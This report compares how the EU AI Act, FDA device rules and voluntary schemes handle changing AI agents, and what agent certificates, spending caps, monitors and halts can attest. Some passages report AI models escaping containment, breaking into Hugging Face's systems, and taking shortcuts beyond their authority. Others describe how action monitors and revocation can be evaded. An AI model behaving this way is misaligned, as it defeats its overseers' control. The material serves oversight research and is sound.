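The AI Act's strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs outside inspection under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and law enforcement.

The provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The Act's definitions, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, describe this as demonstrating whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. These include requirements for risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

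For most purposes on the list, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems, so an EU approval can be a company's own declaration, with no outside reviewer like Apple's. A medical device that needs outside inspection goes instead to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to inspect products.

### Which changes reopen an EU approval

The Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that reopens approval. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, divides the definition in Article 3(23) into three conditions. The change must come after the system is on the market. It must not have been foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

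The law treats a substantially modified system as new and requires another conformity assessment. The rule, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, applies even if the modified system stays with its current user. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to decide which employees to promote, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. The initial assessment covered none of these changes, so they would probably count as a substantial modification.

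Smaller changes are harder to classify. If the retailer lowers the cut-off score on a settings screen, the code and training data stay the same, but the system shortlists different people. CERRE leaves open whether this needs a new assessment and asks the European Commission for guidance. The same uncertainty would apply to many server-side switches.

Providers can avoid some of this uncertainty by describing changes beforehand. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider settled them in the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how much to include, since a broader first assessment leaves fewer changes that could reopen it.

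An update that follows such a plan can still cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses several AI systems from different companies. One predicts how risky an operation will be for each patient. Another uses that prediction to decide how far a patient's vital signs can worsen on the ward before it alerts staff.

The first company retrains its system on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the predictions for elderly patients become more accurate. But the maker of the alert system tested it with the old predictions, so its warnings may now be worse. Neither company has necessarily made a substantial modification, and the alert system's maker has changed nothing. An agent that relies on other companies' tools can have the same problem.

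### Monitoring and withdrawal

Article 72 requires providers to keep looking for such problems. They must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The maker of the hospital's alert system should eventually see in its data that the warnings have got worse, but by then they may have affected patients.

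High-risk systems must also log events automatically. Organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can demand logs from the provider. If the parking agent were high-risk, an authority could therefore obtain its log even if whoever ran the agent did not volunteer it.

National market surveillance authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. They can also request documents and source code and use some of their powers remotely, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate it issued.

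### The delayed timetable and guidance on agents

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The first were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for listed purposes now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

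One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the law, a provider who follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements, and so doesn't have to work out what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" means. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

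Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will mostly be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to release a system early and then avoid major changes, including ones that might make it safer.

The European Commission's guidance on AI agents is still limited. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, so the ordinary rules apply to them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

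In May 2026 the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These discuss agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. They deal with whether a system is high-risk, while separate guidelines on substantial modification were still being prepared when CERRE wrote in June. The Commission also plans a voluntary monitoring template, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

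Our parking agent would probably never need a conformity assessment, because booking car parks is not on the list. Other EU rules still apply to it. The AI Act requires it to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Data protection law limits what it can remember about them, and Spain's data protection authority has advised that an agent's memory should keep each user's data separate and set strict limits on how long it is kept. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require most connected software sold in the EU to be secure against attack.

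But Nannini and colleagues find that if an agent like this is neither high-risk nor built into a physical product, no EU law requires anyone to check before release that its normal operation won't harm people. For example, the agent could pay the wrong account even if no one attacked it.

### Approving future changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and companies generally need a new review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve some of these changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts:

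- A description of the specific changes the company intends to make, and how the device should perform after each one.
- A protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the release of the update, and the results it must achieve first.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it approves both, the company doesn't have to apply again for the planned changes, including those the software makes automatically. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same contents.

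Before releasing an update, the company must check that the plan describes the change and that it has followed the protocol. If both are true, it records the change and releases the update. If the plan doesn't describe the change, the FDA's ordinary rules determine whether the company has to apply again. If the plan describes the change but the updated device fails its tests, the company can't release it under the plan.

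*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery. Its developers released the update under an approved plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (detecting enough of the people who had the disease) and specificity (correctly clearing enough of those who didn't). The developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to make sure the new one was not meaningfully worse for any of them.

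The FDA's rules also limit gradual drift from one product to the next. A company can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its new device with the older one as it was before those changes. Otherwise, a series of small planned changes could change the standard for later products without the FDA examining the result.

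Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. The FDA can also require a plan to include notification if the device stops working as intended. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. It can also withdraw approval of the highest-risk devices. The guidance is not binding, and FDA slides describe plans as optional, but a company that relies on an approved plan has to follow it.

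Relatively few AI devices have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 30 among the 295 devices cleared in 2025 (10%). The two counts may have selected devices differently, so they don't prove that interest is falling. Neither count shows how many devices have been updated under a plan.

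### One agent and three changes

To compare the European and American tests, suppose a company makes an agent for patients who have gone home after heart surgery. It reads their daily blood pressure readings and their messages, then ranks the patients so that a nurse can call the most urgent cases first. Suppose also that the EU's rules for medical devices have taken effect, and that the agent has passed an EU conformity assessment and an FDA review.

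The company then gives the agent a tool for changing the dose of a patient's medicine. This changes the agent's purpose from advising a nurse to treating patients, so EU law requires a new assessment unless the first one covered the tool. The FDA would generally require a new application too, because the tool affects the device's intended use.

A less powerful tool might not trigger either test. If the tool let the agent look up which nurses were on duty, the company could argue that the risks had not changed. Nannini and colleagues also argue that an agent is behaving normally when it chooses among tools the provider has already documented and tested, and that this does not reopen approval. That seems reasonable as long as the tools stay the same, but a connector's owner can change what a tool does while the documentation still lists it under the same name.

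Next, the company replaces the agent's language model with a newer version. CERRE treats a similar swap as a borderline case that depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. Article 43(4) may not help the company, because it concerns systems that continue to learn, and the company has replaced one finished model with another. The company has a better argument if its initial assessment named model updates as a planned change and set the tests they must pass.

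An FDA plan could include the same tests, and the company couldn't use the plan to release a model that failed them. But the plan has to describe specific changes, and nobody can describe in much detail a model that another company has not yet built. The FDA might accept a plan to retrain a known model more readily than a plan to adopt whatever model the company's supplier releases next.

Both tests also depend on the company knowing about the change. If the supplier replaces the model on its own server without telling anyone, nobody will ask whether the new version needs approval. The company could check for this by regularly giving the agent the same patient records and comparing its rankings. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed comparing answers in a similar way to judge when a modified general-purpose model should legally count as a new one.

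Finally, the agent stores notes about its work for a month. Early on, a nurse tells it that one patient's alarming reading came from a loose cuff. The agent writes a note that this brand of cuff often gives false alarms. By the end of the month, it ranks every patient using that brand lower, including one whose blood pressure is dangerously high. The company has not changed the code, the model or the tools.

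Under EU law, the memory itself would not be a substantial modification if the company had foreseen it, tested it and set limits on its effects. Ignoring dangerous readings would presumably fall outside those limits. Nannini and colleagues call this kind of drift the hardest case, because EU product law is written for changes that happen at a particular moment, such as the release of an update, but the agent's behaviour shifts a little with each note.

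The FDA's predetermined change control plans can cover a model that software retrains automatically. They are less suited to notes that leave the model unchanged, and a new note may not count as a modification of the device.

| Change | EU test | FDA test | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for changing doses | Catches it, unless the first assessment covered the tool | Catches it, because the intended use changes | A later change to the tool by its owner |
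| A new model version | Catches it if it affects compliance and the first assessment did not foresee it | Catches it if it is significant and the plan doesn't cover it | A swap that the company doesn't know about |
| A month of stored memory | Catches it only if someone notices that the agent has left its assessed limits | May not treat it as a modification | A gradual change that nobody measures |

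The company is therefore most likely to discover the memory problem through monitoring, which takes a lot of data. Suppose the agent ranked 1% of patients wrongly when it was approved, and its notes have doubled that to 2%. If nurses check 500 rankings, they should expect about 5 errors at the old rate and 10 at the new one. If the company investigates whenever they find 10 or more, it would have a false alarm only about 3% of the time at the old rate. But at the new rate, the nurses would find fewer than 10 errors almost half the time, and the company wouldn't investigate.

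With 2,000 rankings and a threshold of 29 errors, the company would detect the doubling more than 95% of the time, with about the same risk of a false alarm. A small hospital might take months to collect that many rankings. Even then, a serious problem might not show up in the overall error rate if only a few patients used the suspect cuff.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save dated copies of an agent's memory, tools and rules, monitor its behaviour against the original assessment, and set thresholds that trigger a reassessment. They conclude that a high-risk agent does not meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. That conclusion seems right for an agent that rewrites its memory without keeping a record. The heart surgery agent's makers could avoid much of the difficulty by having a nurse approve each note before the agent uses it with other patients, though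 the agent would learn more slowly.

### Voluntary schemes for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and make named people responsible for the agent. It also advises them to test the agent before use, introduce it gradually, and keep monitoring it afterwards. These recommendations suit the parking agent better than much of EU law does, because they don't depend on whether its purpose is on a list. But they are voluntary, and the framework does not approve products, so when an agent changes, there is no approval for an authority to reopen or withdraw.

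In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The work includes agent security and ways for an agent to prove its identity and permissions. NIST does not license agents, and its standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also works on insuring them. Unlike Singapore's framework, it offers a certificate. An outside auditor checks the applicant's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent fail. The certificate lasts a year, with technical tests at least every three months. No law requires the certificate, but a customer can make it a condition of a contract.

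Testing every three months is frequent compared with Apple's review, which mostly happens once per version, but an agent's connectors can change much faster. A harmful change that arrived at a random point between two tests would be in use for about six weeks on average before the next test. The testers would also have to use an agent with its accumulated memory, because a clean copy would not contain the note about blood pressure cuffs.

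| Scheme | Is it binding? | What it approves | What reopens approval | Monitoring after approval | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A system for a stated purpose | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Performance data, logs and incident reports | National authorities, or a notified body for its own certificates |
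| FDA device rules | Yes, though a plan is optional | A device and any planned changes | A significant change outside the plan | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The FDA |
| Singapore's framework | No | Nothing | Does not apply | Recommends continuous monitoring | Does not apply |
| NIST's agent initiative | No | Nothing | Does not apply | None required | Does not apply |
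| AIUC-1 | Only if a contract requires it | An agent and its company's safeguards | The yearly renewal | Tests at least every three months | The certifier |

### Would constant reassessment stop useful updates?

A rule that reopened approval after every change would also delay improvements. According to Innolitics, AI devices cleared by the FDA in 2025 had waited an average of 150 days. If the makers of the heart surgery agent improved it every month and applied each time, they would have about five newer versions when the FDA cleared the first. Patients would be treated with that first version, including any faults the company had fixed in later ones. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns of such bottlenecks for surgical AI that learns from use.

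The FDA lets companies get many changes approved together, and it says plans are often the "least burdensome" way to update an AI device. The EU offers a similar route for changes foreseen in the initial assessment. When a change does reopen approval, CERRE cites the Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules, which allows a company to reuse tests and documents for any part of the product that the change does not affect. If the heart surgery agent gained a tool for changing doses, its makers might not have to repeat their tests of how it reads blood pressure.

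This works well for changes that a company can describe and test in advance, such as retraining a model on more patients. It works less well when the company doesn't know what its supplier will release or what the agent will write to its memory. A plan broad enough to cover those changes would leave the regulator knowing very little about what it was approving.

The low uptake of FDA plans also suggests that they don't solve the problem for everyone. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Some companies may not know what they will want to change, while others may expect only small changes that need no new application. Counts of devices with plans don't distinguish between these reasons.

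*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus, which postponed those requirements, only bought time. The postponement gives companies longer to prepare, but it does not settle whether lowering a cut-off score or replacing a model will reopen an approval. A company building a high-risk agent now has to decide what to include in its first assessment before it knows how regulators will treat such changes.

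## What can a certificate for an AI agent attest?

A company seeking a certificate for its agent has to decide what it wants the certifier to promise. For example, an online shop might use an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, and can pay refunds of up to £200 at a time. The certifier could make a promise about the agent's behaviour, such as that it pays only people who are owed a refund, or about its limits, such as that it can't pay out more than £5,000 in any hour.

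The two promises need different evidence. For the first, the certifier has to test the agent on sample cases and hope that later cases resemble them. The results are harder to trust if the model detects signs that it is being tested. For the second, the certifier can examine the payment software that applies the cap. That software doesn't interpret customers' messages, so if it works, the cap holds regardless of what customers write or which model the shop uses.

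In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) recommend that certificates contain only claims that someone can feasibly check. Their examples include which tools an agent can reach, how independently it may act, and how it handles sensitive information. They are more doubtful about promises that an agent will never break a safety rule.

However, a promise about an agent's limits doesn't cover how it behaves within them. An agent that paid £5,000 an hour to fraudsters and refused every honest customer would stay within its cap. The shop would still want evidence about the agent's behaviour, just as Apple uses human reviewers as well as the sandbox.

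| What the certifier could state | App-store precedent | How to check it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can use only certain tools and permissions | The iPhone's entitlements and sandbox | Inspect its credentials and attempt forbidden actions | The agent misuses a permitted tool, or the tool's owner changes it |
| Its spending and rate of action can't exceed a cap | None close, though the phone's ban on unsigned machine code also holds whatever an app tries | Send too many requests, including several at once | The counter has a bug, or losses build up below the cap |
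| An execution monitor checks each action | The separate message screen in iOS 6, where only the user could press "Send" | Attempt forbidden actions and sequences | Permitted actions add up to harm |
| Its parts stay fixed until someone retests them | Code signing, and a review of each new version | Compare digital fingerprints and change records | A supplier changes a model unannounced, or the agent's memory changes |
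| Auditors sample its work, and the company reports incidents | The stores' checks after release | Compare random cases with independent records | Rare or targeted harm escapes the sample |
| A known party is responsible for it and can revoke its authority or halt it | Developer identity checks, and Google's remote deletion of apps | Hold timed drills and look for later actions | The order arrives late or misses a copy |

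### Permissions and tools

A list of an agent's tools is of little use if the agent also holds the shop's banking password, which it could use for things the list omits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary keeps such credentials, checks each request against what the user has permitted, and carries out the action itself. For the shop, the intermediary could be a payment service that refunds only existing orders, and only to the card that paid for them. The certifier can test the service directly by requesting a refund to a different card.

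*A2AS* (2025) proposes "behavior certificates" for agents. Despite the name, these mostly set limits, such as read-only access to certain files, which software enforces while the agent runs. A company can inspect its own agent and sign the certificate itself. That signature would not be evidence of an outside inspection, just as it wasn't for the certificates Android developers used to make for themselves.

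Even an accurate list may allow more than the user intended. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its authority but that also offered a tempting shortcut outside it. Agents sometimes took the shortcut although nobody was attacking them. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without exceeding the agent's authority, so the breaches were largely avoidable. The legal rule most often at stake was data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than a task requires.

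A certifier should record everything an agent's credentials allow it to do, including actions its instructions forbid. For example, a refund agent may need only one order but have access to a customer's entire purchase history. Instructing the agent not to look at the other orders does not guarantee that it won't.

### A cap on refunds

Suppose the refund agent can make 30 payments a minute. At £200 each, a fault could cost the shop £6,000 a minute. If staff take 10 minutes to notice and the system takes another 35 seconds to halt the agent, the loss can reach:

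(10 + 35/60) × £6,000 = £63,500

The shop loses £60,000 of this in the ten minutes before anyone notices the fault, and £3,500 during the halt. Noticing the fault one minute sooner would save more than making the halt instant.

Now suppose the payment service enforces a cap of £5,000 an hour. The faulty agent reaches the cap after 25 payments, in 50 seconds, and the service refuses the next one. The loss in any hour is at most £5,000, however the model behaves and even if nobody has noticed the fault.

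To limit the loss in *any* hour to £5,000, the service must add up the payments from the previous 60 minutes before approving each new one. If the total instead resets at the start of each clock hour, the agent could pay £5,000 just before two o'clock and another £5,000 just after, losing £10,000 in under two minutes.

The certificate also has to state what the cap covers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company system in which a department's spending caps apply to each person separately. If the shop ran ten copies of its agent, each with its own cap, it could lose £50,000 an hour.

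Copies of an agent that share one spending cap can still exceed it if the software doesn't coordinate their payments. Suppose the copies have paid £4,800 this hour. Two of them read that total at the same moment, each concludes there is room for another £200, and both pay, bringing the total to £5,200. Locking the counter prevents this by making the second copy wait until the first has recorded its payment.

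*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overspent on AI model fees, and links 11 entries in the wider catalogue to this kind of sharing. In a test, agents working in parallel exceeded their budget in all 30 runs when the counter was unlocked, but never when it was properly locked. Khan deliberately chose cases of overspending, so the collection can't show how common the problem is.

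Simpler mistakes happen too. *Concordat* (2026), which presents a tool for building agents, reports that an early version did not enforce a dollar budget once it was spent. It also accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative share. The developers fixed both faults in the next version. A certifier should test requests like these, because a guarantee holds only if the code enforces it correctly.

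A cap on model fees that is enforced between calls can also be exceeded by the cost of one call. *Agent Contracts* (2026) explains that the fee depends on how much text the model processes, which is known only after the call finishes. The shop's refunds don't have this problem, since the payment service receives the amount before it pays.

A tight cap also blocks useful work. In *Green SARC* (2026), agents never overspent, but they finished 97% of their tasks with half their usual computing budget and only 49% with a quarter of it. If the shop recalled a faulty kettle, honest customers might claim £5,000 in the first few minutes, and the rest would have to wait. The shop will want someone to be able to raise the cap on such days, and the certifier should check that the agent can't raise it itself.

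### How quickly can someone stop it?

The 35-second figure in the example comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026. It describes a central system that stops the output of models in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system itself fails. OpenAI included the system later that month in *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release.

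日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that OpenAI's system for stopping models acts where the models run, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop button of its own. Most of the delay occurs because servers briefly store their last permission to run a model and keep relying on it. The 35-second limit covers OpenAI's research work, so a shop using an OpenAI model can't assume it could halt its own agent as fast.

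The 35 seconds also don't start until someone decides to act. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. The table shows delays of different lengths applied to the refund agent.

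| Time until the agent stops | Largest loss without a cap | Largest loss with a cap of £5,000 in any hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes 35 seconds | £63,500 | £5,000 |
| 2½ hours | £900,000 | £15,000 |
| 24 hours | £8,640,000 | £120,000 |

The cap and the halt work best together. The cap limits the loss when staff respond slowly, and the halt keeps a series of capped losses from continuing for days. Neither recovers money that has already left. Chan and colleagues suggest "rollbacks", ways to undo an agent's actions. The shop could hold each refund for an hour to give staff time to cancel it.

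A certifier can test a halt by ordering one without warning, timing it, and checking the bank's records for later payments. The test should also measure how long staff take to notice a planted fault, because that part of the delay costs the most and a certificate that gave only the 35-second halt time would omit it.

### When every step is allowed

To enforce a cap, an execution monitor only needs to keep a running total. Within the limits Schneider identified, it can check much more, such as whether an order exists and whether the shop has already refunded it.

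The main difficulty is that a series of permitted actions can do harm. Suppose any refund above £200 needs a manager's approval. A customer demands £1,000 for a £200 jacket, and the agent makes five payments of £200. A monitor that checks each payment separately will allow all five. A monitor that adds up the refunds for each order will stop the second, but only because its designer thought of that rule.

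*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes monitors that assess each action against everything the agent has done in the task. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential database or to email someone outside the company, but an email sent just after reading the database could be a leak. The monitor would allow the action, pause it for human review, or block it.

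The paper acknowledges several unsolved problems. The monitor scores how risky each action looks, but nobody yet has the data to show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. Many small changes in behaviour may each score too low to trigger a response. An agent that can write and run its own code might also act outside the monitor's view. The paper presents no experiments, and two of its three authors work for a company that is developing such a system. *AGATE* (2026) adds that a monitor may see the agent's request to another company's service but not what that service does next.

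Even a monitor with a record of the whole task cannot detect some harms, such as the address-book leak through adverts. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to consider a customer's postcode. Two customers send the same complaint about the same product, and the agent pays one and refuses the other because of where they live, though either decision could be reasonable on its own.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. Some rules forbid an agent's disclosures from depending on certain information. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of these rules, however good the model inside it is. If it raised an alarm about our refusal, for example, it would raise the same alarm about a fair agent that refused both customers, and that alarm would be false.

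The team showed nine language models a constructed example of such a violation, one action at a time, and the models almost always approved it. The same models detected the problem when they were shown both runs together. None of the six commercial and research guardrails in the survey compared runs this way.

In a separate test, an agent combined disclosures in a way that exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A monitor that checked only whether each action fitted the user's request made no measurable difference, but one that checked the combination of disclosures prevented every failure. Better monitors can therefore stop some harmful series of actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every kind of failure tested because of its own behaviour, not because a monitor intervened.

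A certifier can test for the postcode problem by submitting pairs of complaints that differ only in the postcode. It would need many pairs, since the model's answers vary. If the agent paid out on 160 of 200 complaints with one kind of postcode and 130 of 200 with the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand tests. Because this is evidence about behaviour, the certifier would have to repeat the test when the model changed.

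### Fixed versions and staged reviews

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes something like code signing for agents. Its certificate would apply to one version each of the code, the model, and a formal description of the business. A change to any of them would void the certificate, which would also expire after a set time. The proposal still needs practical testing. For example, it requires an agent to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements, and no agent in the pilot study did.

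Fingerprints work for files the shop controls, but they can't keep a supplier's model from changing or determine what messages the agent will read. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) suggests listing everything an agent depends on, then testing the agent on a schedule and after any change to its models, tools, permissions or sources of information. The tests are meant to find failures early, not to prove that the agent is always right.

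*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body certify how independently an agent can act. If the agent or its environment changed, the developer would have to repeat the whole procedure. This rule is simple but expensive for a developer that edits its agent's instructions every week. A certifier could reduce the work by certifying each claim separately. For example, a new model can't alter a spending cap enforced by the payment service, so after a model change the certifier would need to repeat only the tests of behaviour. A change to the payment service would require new tests of the cap.

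OpenAI reviews its own most capable models again each time it gives them more access, as 日本時事新聞 describes:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages and the company's source code | The model's training, automatic filters and monitoring |
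| Public release | Whatever customers connect to it | The model's training, automatic filters and investigations afterwards |

OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. Before staff can use the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews warnings from staff use, and outside testers examine the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training a model or not release it.

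OpenAI tightened these requirements after a research model escaped containment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The stages improve on ordinary app review because reviewers learn how a model behaves in real work before the public gets it. But staff are not a random sample of customers, and OpenAI largely judges its own evidence. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

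The shop could copy the idea with smaller steps. At first, its agent might only recommend refunds to staff. Then it might pay refunds of up to £20 each, so the fault in the example would cost at most £6,350, even without an hourly cap. The agent would get the £200 limit only after an auditor had checked its work at the £20 limit.

### Audits and incident reports

An audit of the refund agent could use a random sample, unlike the stores' published checks. The auditor might pick 300 refunds each month and compare them with the original orders. If all 300 were justified, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of wrong refunds below about 1%. An agent that made 20,000 refunds a month could still have made up to 200 wrong ones, worth as much as £40,000.

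The auditor should pick the cases from the bank's records rather than the agent's log, because a faulty agent may keep a faulty log. The sample should also include requests the agent refused, or the auditor will miss customers it unfairly turned away. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends that agents keep records of who authorised them, what they accessed, when they acted, what users confirmed, and any unusual results, so that people can settle disputes later.

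Incident reports can reveal rare problems that sampling misses, but only if the company admits to them. Under OpenAI's policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreements. An outside certifier could compare the shop's reports with customers' complaints and refunds the bank has queried.

### Identity and revocation

Someone has to be accountable when an agent pays the wrong people. Chan and colleagues suggest linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, as number plates link cars to their owners. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when necessary. Even so, less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and a leak could help attackers choose their targets.

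*AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent can't prove its identity by how it acts, because it may respond differently to the same request. The paper discusses a proposal for an official register that names an owner for every credential an agent uses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that the owner give the agent a time-limited digital credential that the owner can cancel early.

These schemes need an issuer that everyone trusts. Websites have Let's Encrypt, which provides free certificates that browsers accept, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds no equivalent for agents and nobody with the standing and money to create one. It adds that without a central provider there is no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Short-lived credentials reduce this problem but don't suit agents that run for months. When agents delegate work to other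 agents, one unverifiable agent in the chain undermines the checks on every agent after it, according to a formal result cited in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

Even a central provider may wrongly believe it has revoked an agent's authority. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested a system with eight gateways, which are services that pass an agent's requests to its tools. Two receivers each had to forward the revocation to four gateways. Both confirmed they had received and stored it, but the researchers had blocked one from forwarding it. In every round, 112 of the 225 later requests still took effect.

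The result shows that a message confirming receipt of a revocation is poor proof that it took effect, though not how often revocation fails in practice, because the researchers designed the fault to affect about half the requests. Liu and colleagues would count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing requests and separate records show that no forbidden action took effect during a set period. For the shop, the certifier would cancel the agent's authority, attempt a refund by every known route, and then check with the bank whether any went through, but this test would miss any route that nobody had listed.

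### Can a certificate stay up to date?

AIUC-1 already requires regular retests, and other proposals would make checking continuous. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which discusses the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, suggests certifying that a product is enrolled in a continuing process of attack tests and repairs, rather than that it was secure on one date. A claim of enrolment is easier to keep true, but it is weaker, because the refund agent could be enrolled on the day its fault began. The certificate would be more useful if it linked to the latest results and lapsed when tests failed or stopped.

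Another approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve.

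*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's safety case, which argued that its model could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of its own. The reviewers could not tell exactly what the argument was about because they found no clear definition of the system. That definition should have covered the model, its tools and where it would run. They also warned that a safety case gradually loses its validity unnoticed unless someone is responsible for updating it.

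*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes problems with continuously updated safety cases. They can produce more evidence than people can assess, their arguments are hard to revise automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and there are no common standards for doing so. The shop could keep its case short by relying on the cap to limit the largest possible loss and updating only the evidence about which customers get refunds.

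### Cost, privacy and who pays

Unlike a spending cap, close monitoring is expensive to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself instead of charging customers, which a smaller company might not be able to do. Human checks cost even more, since an auditor who spent ten minutes on each of the 300 refunds in the monthly sample would need 50 hours.

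Better evidence can also mean less privacy. To judge whether a refund was fair, an auditor may need to read a customer's complaint, which could mention an illness or a divorce. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of records. Auditors could routinely see the agent's actions and the monitor's decisions, but would need a specific reason to open the messages.

If the shop chooses and pays its own certifier, it may prefer one that does few checks. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to do the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly *less* trustworthy than sites without it. One possible reason is that dishonest sites had more to gain from a seal and were unlikely to fail the inspection.

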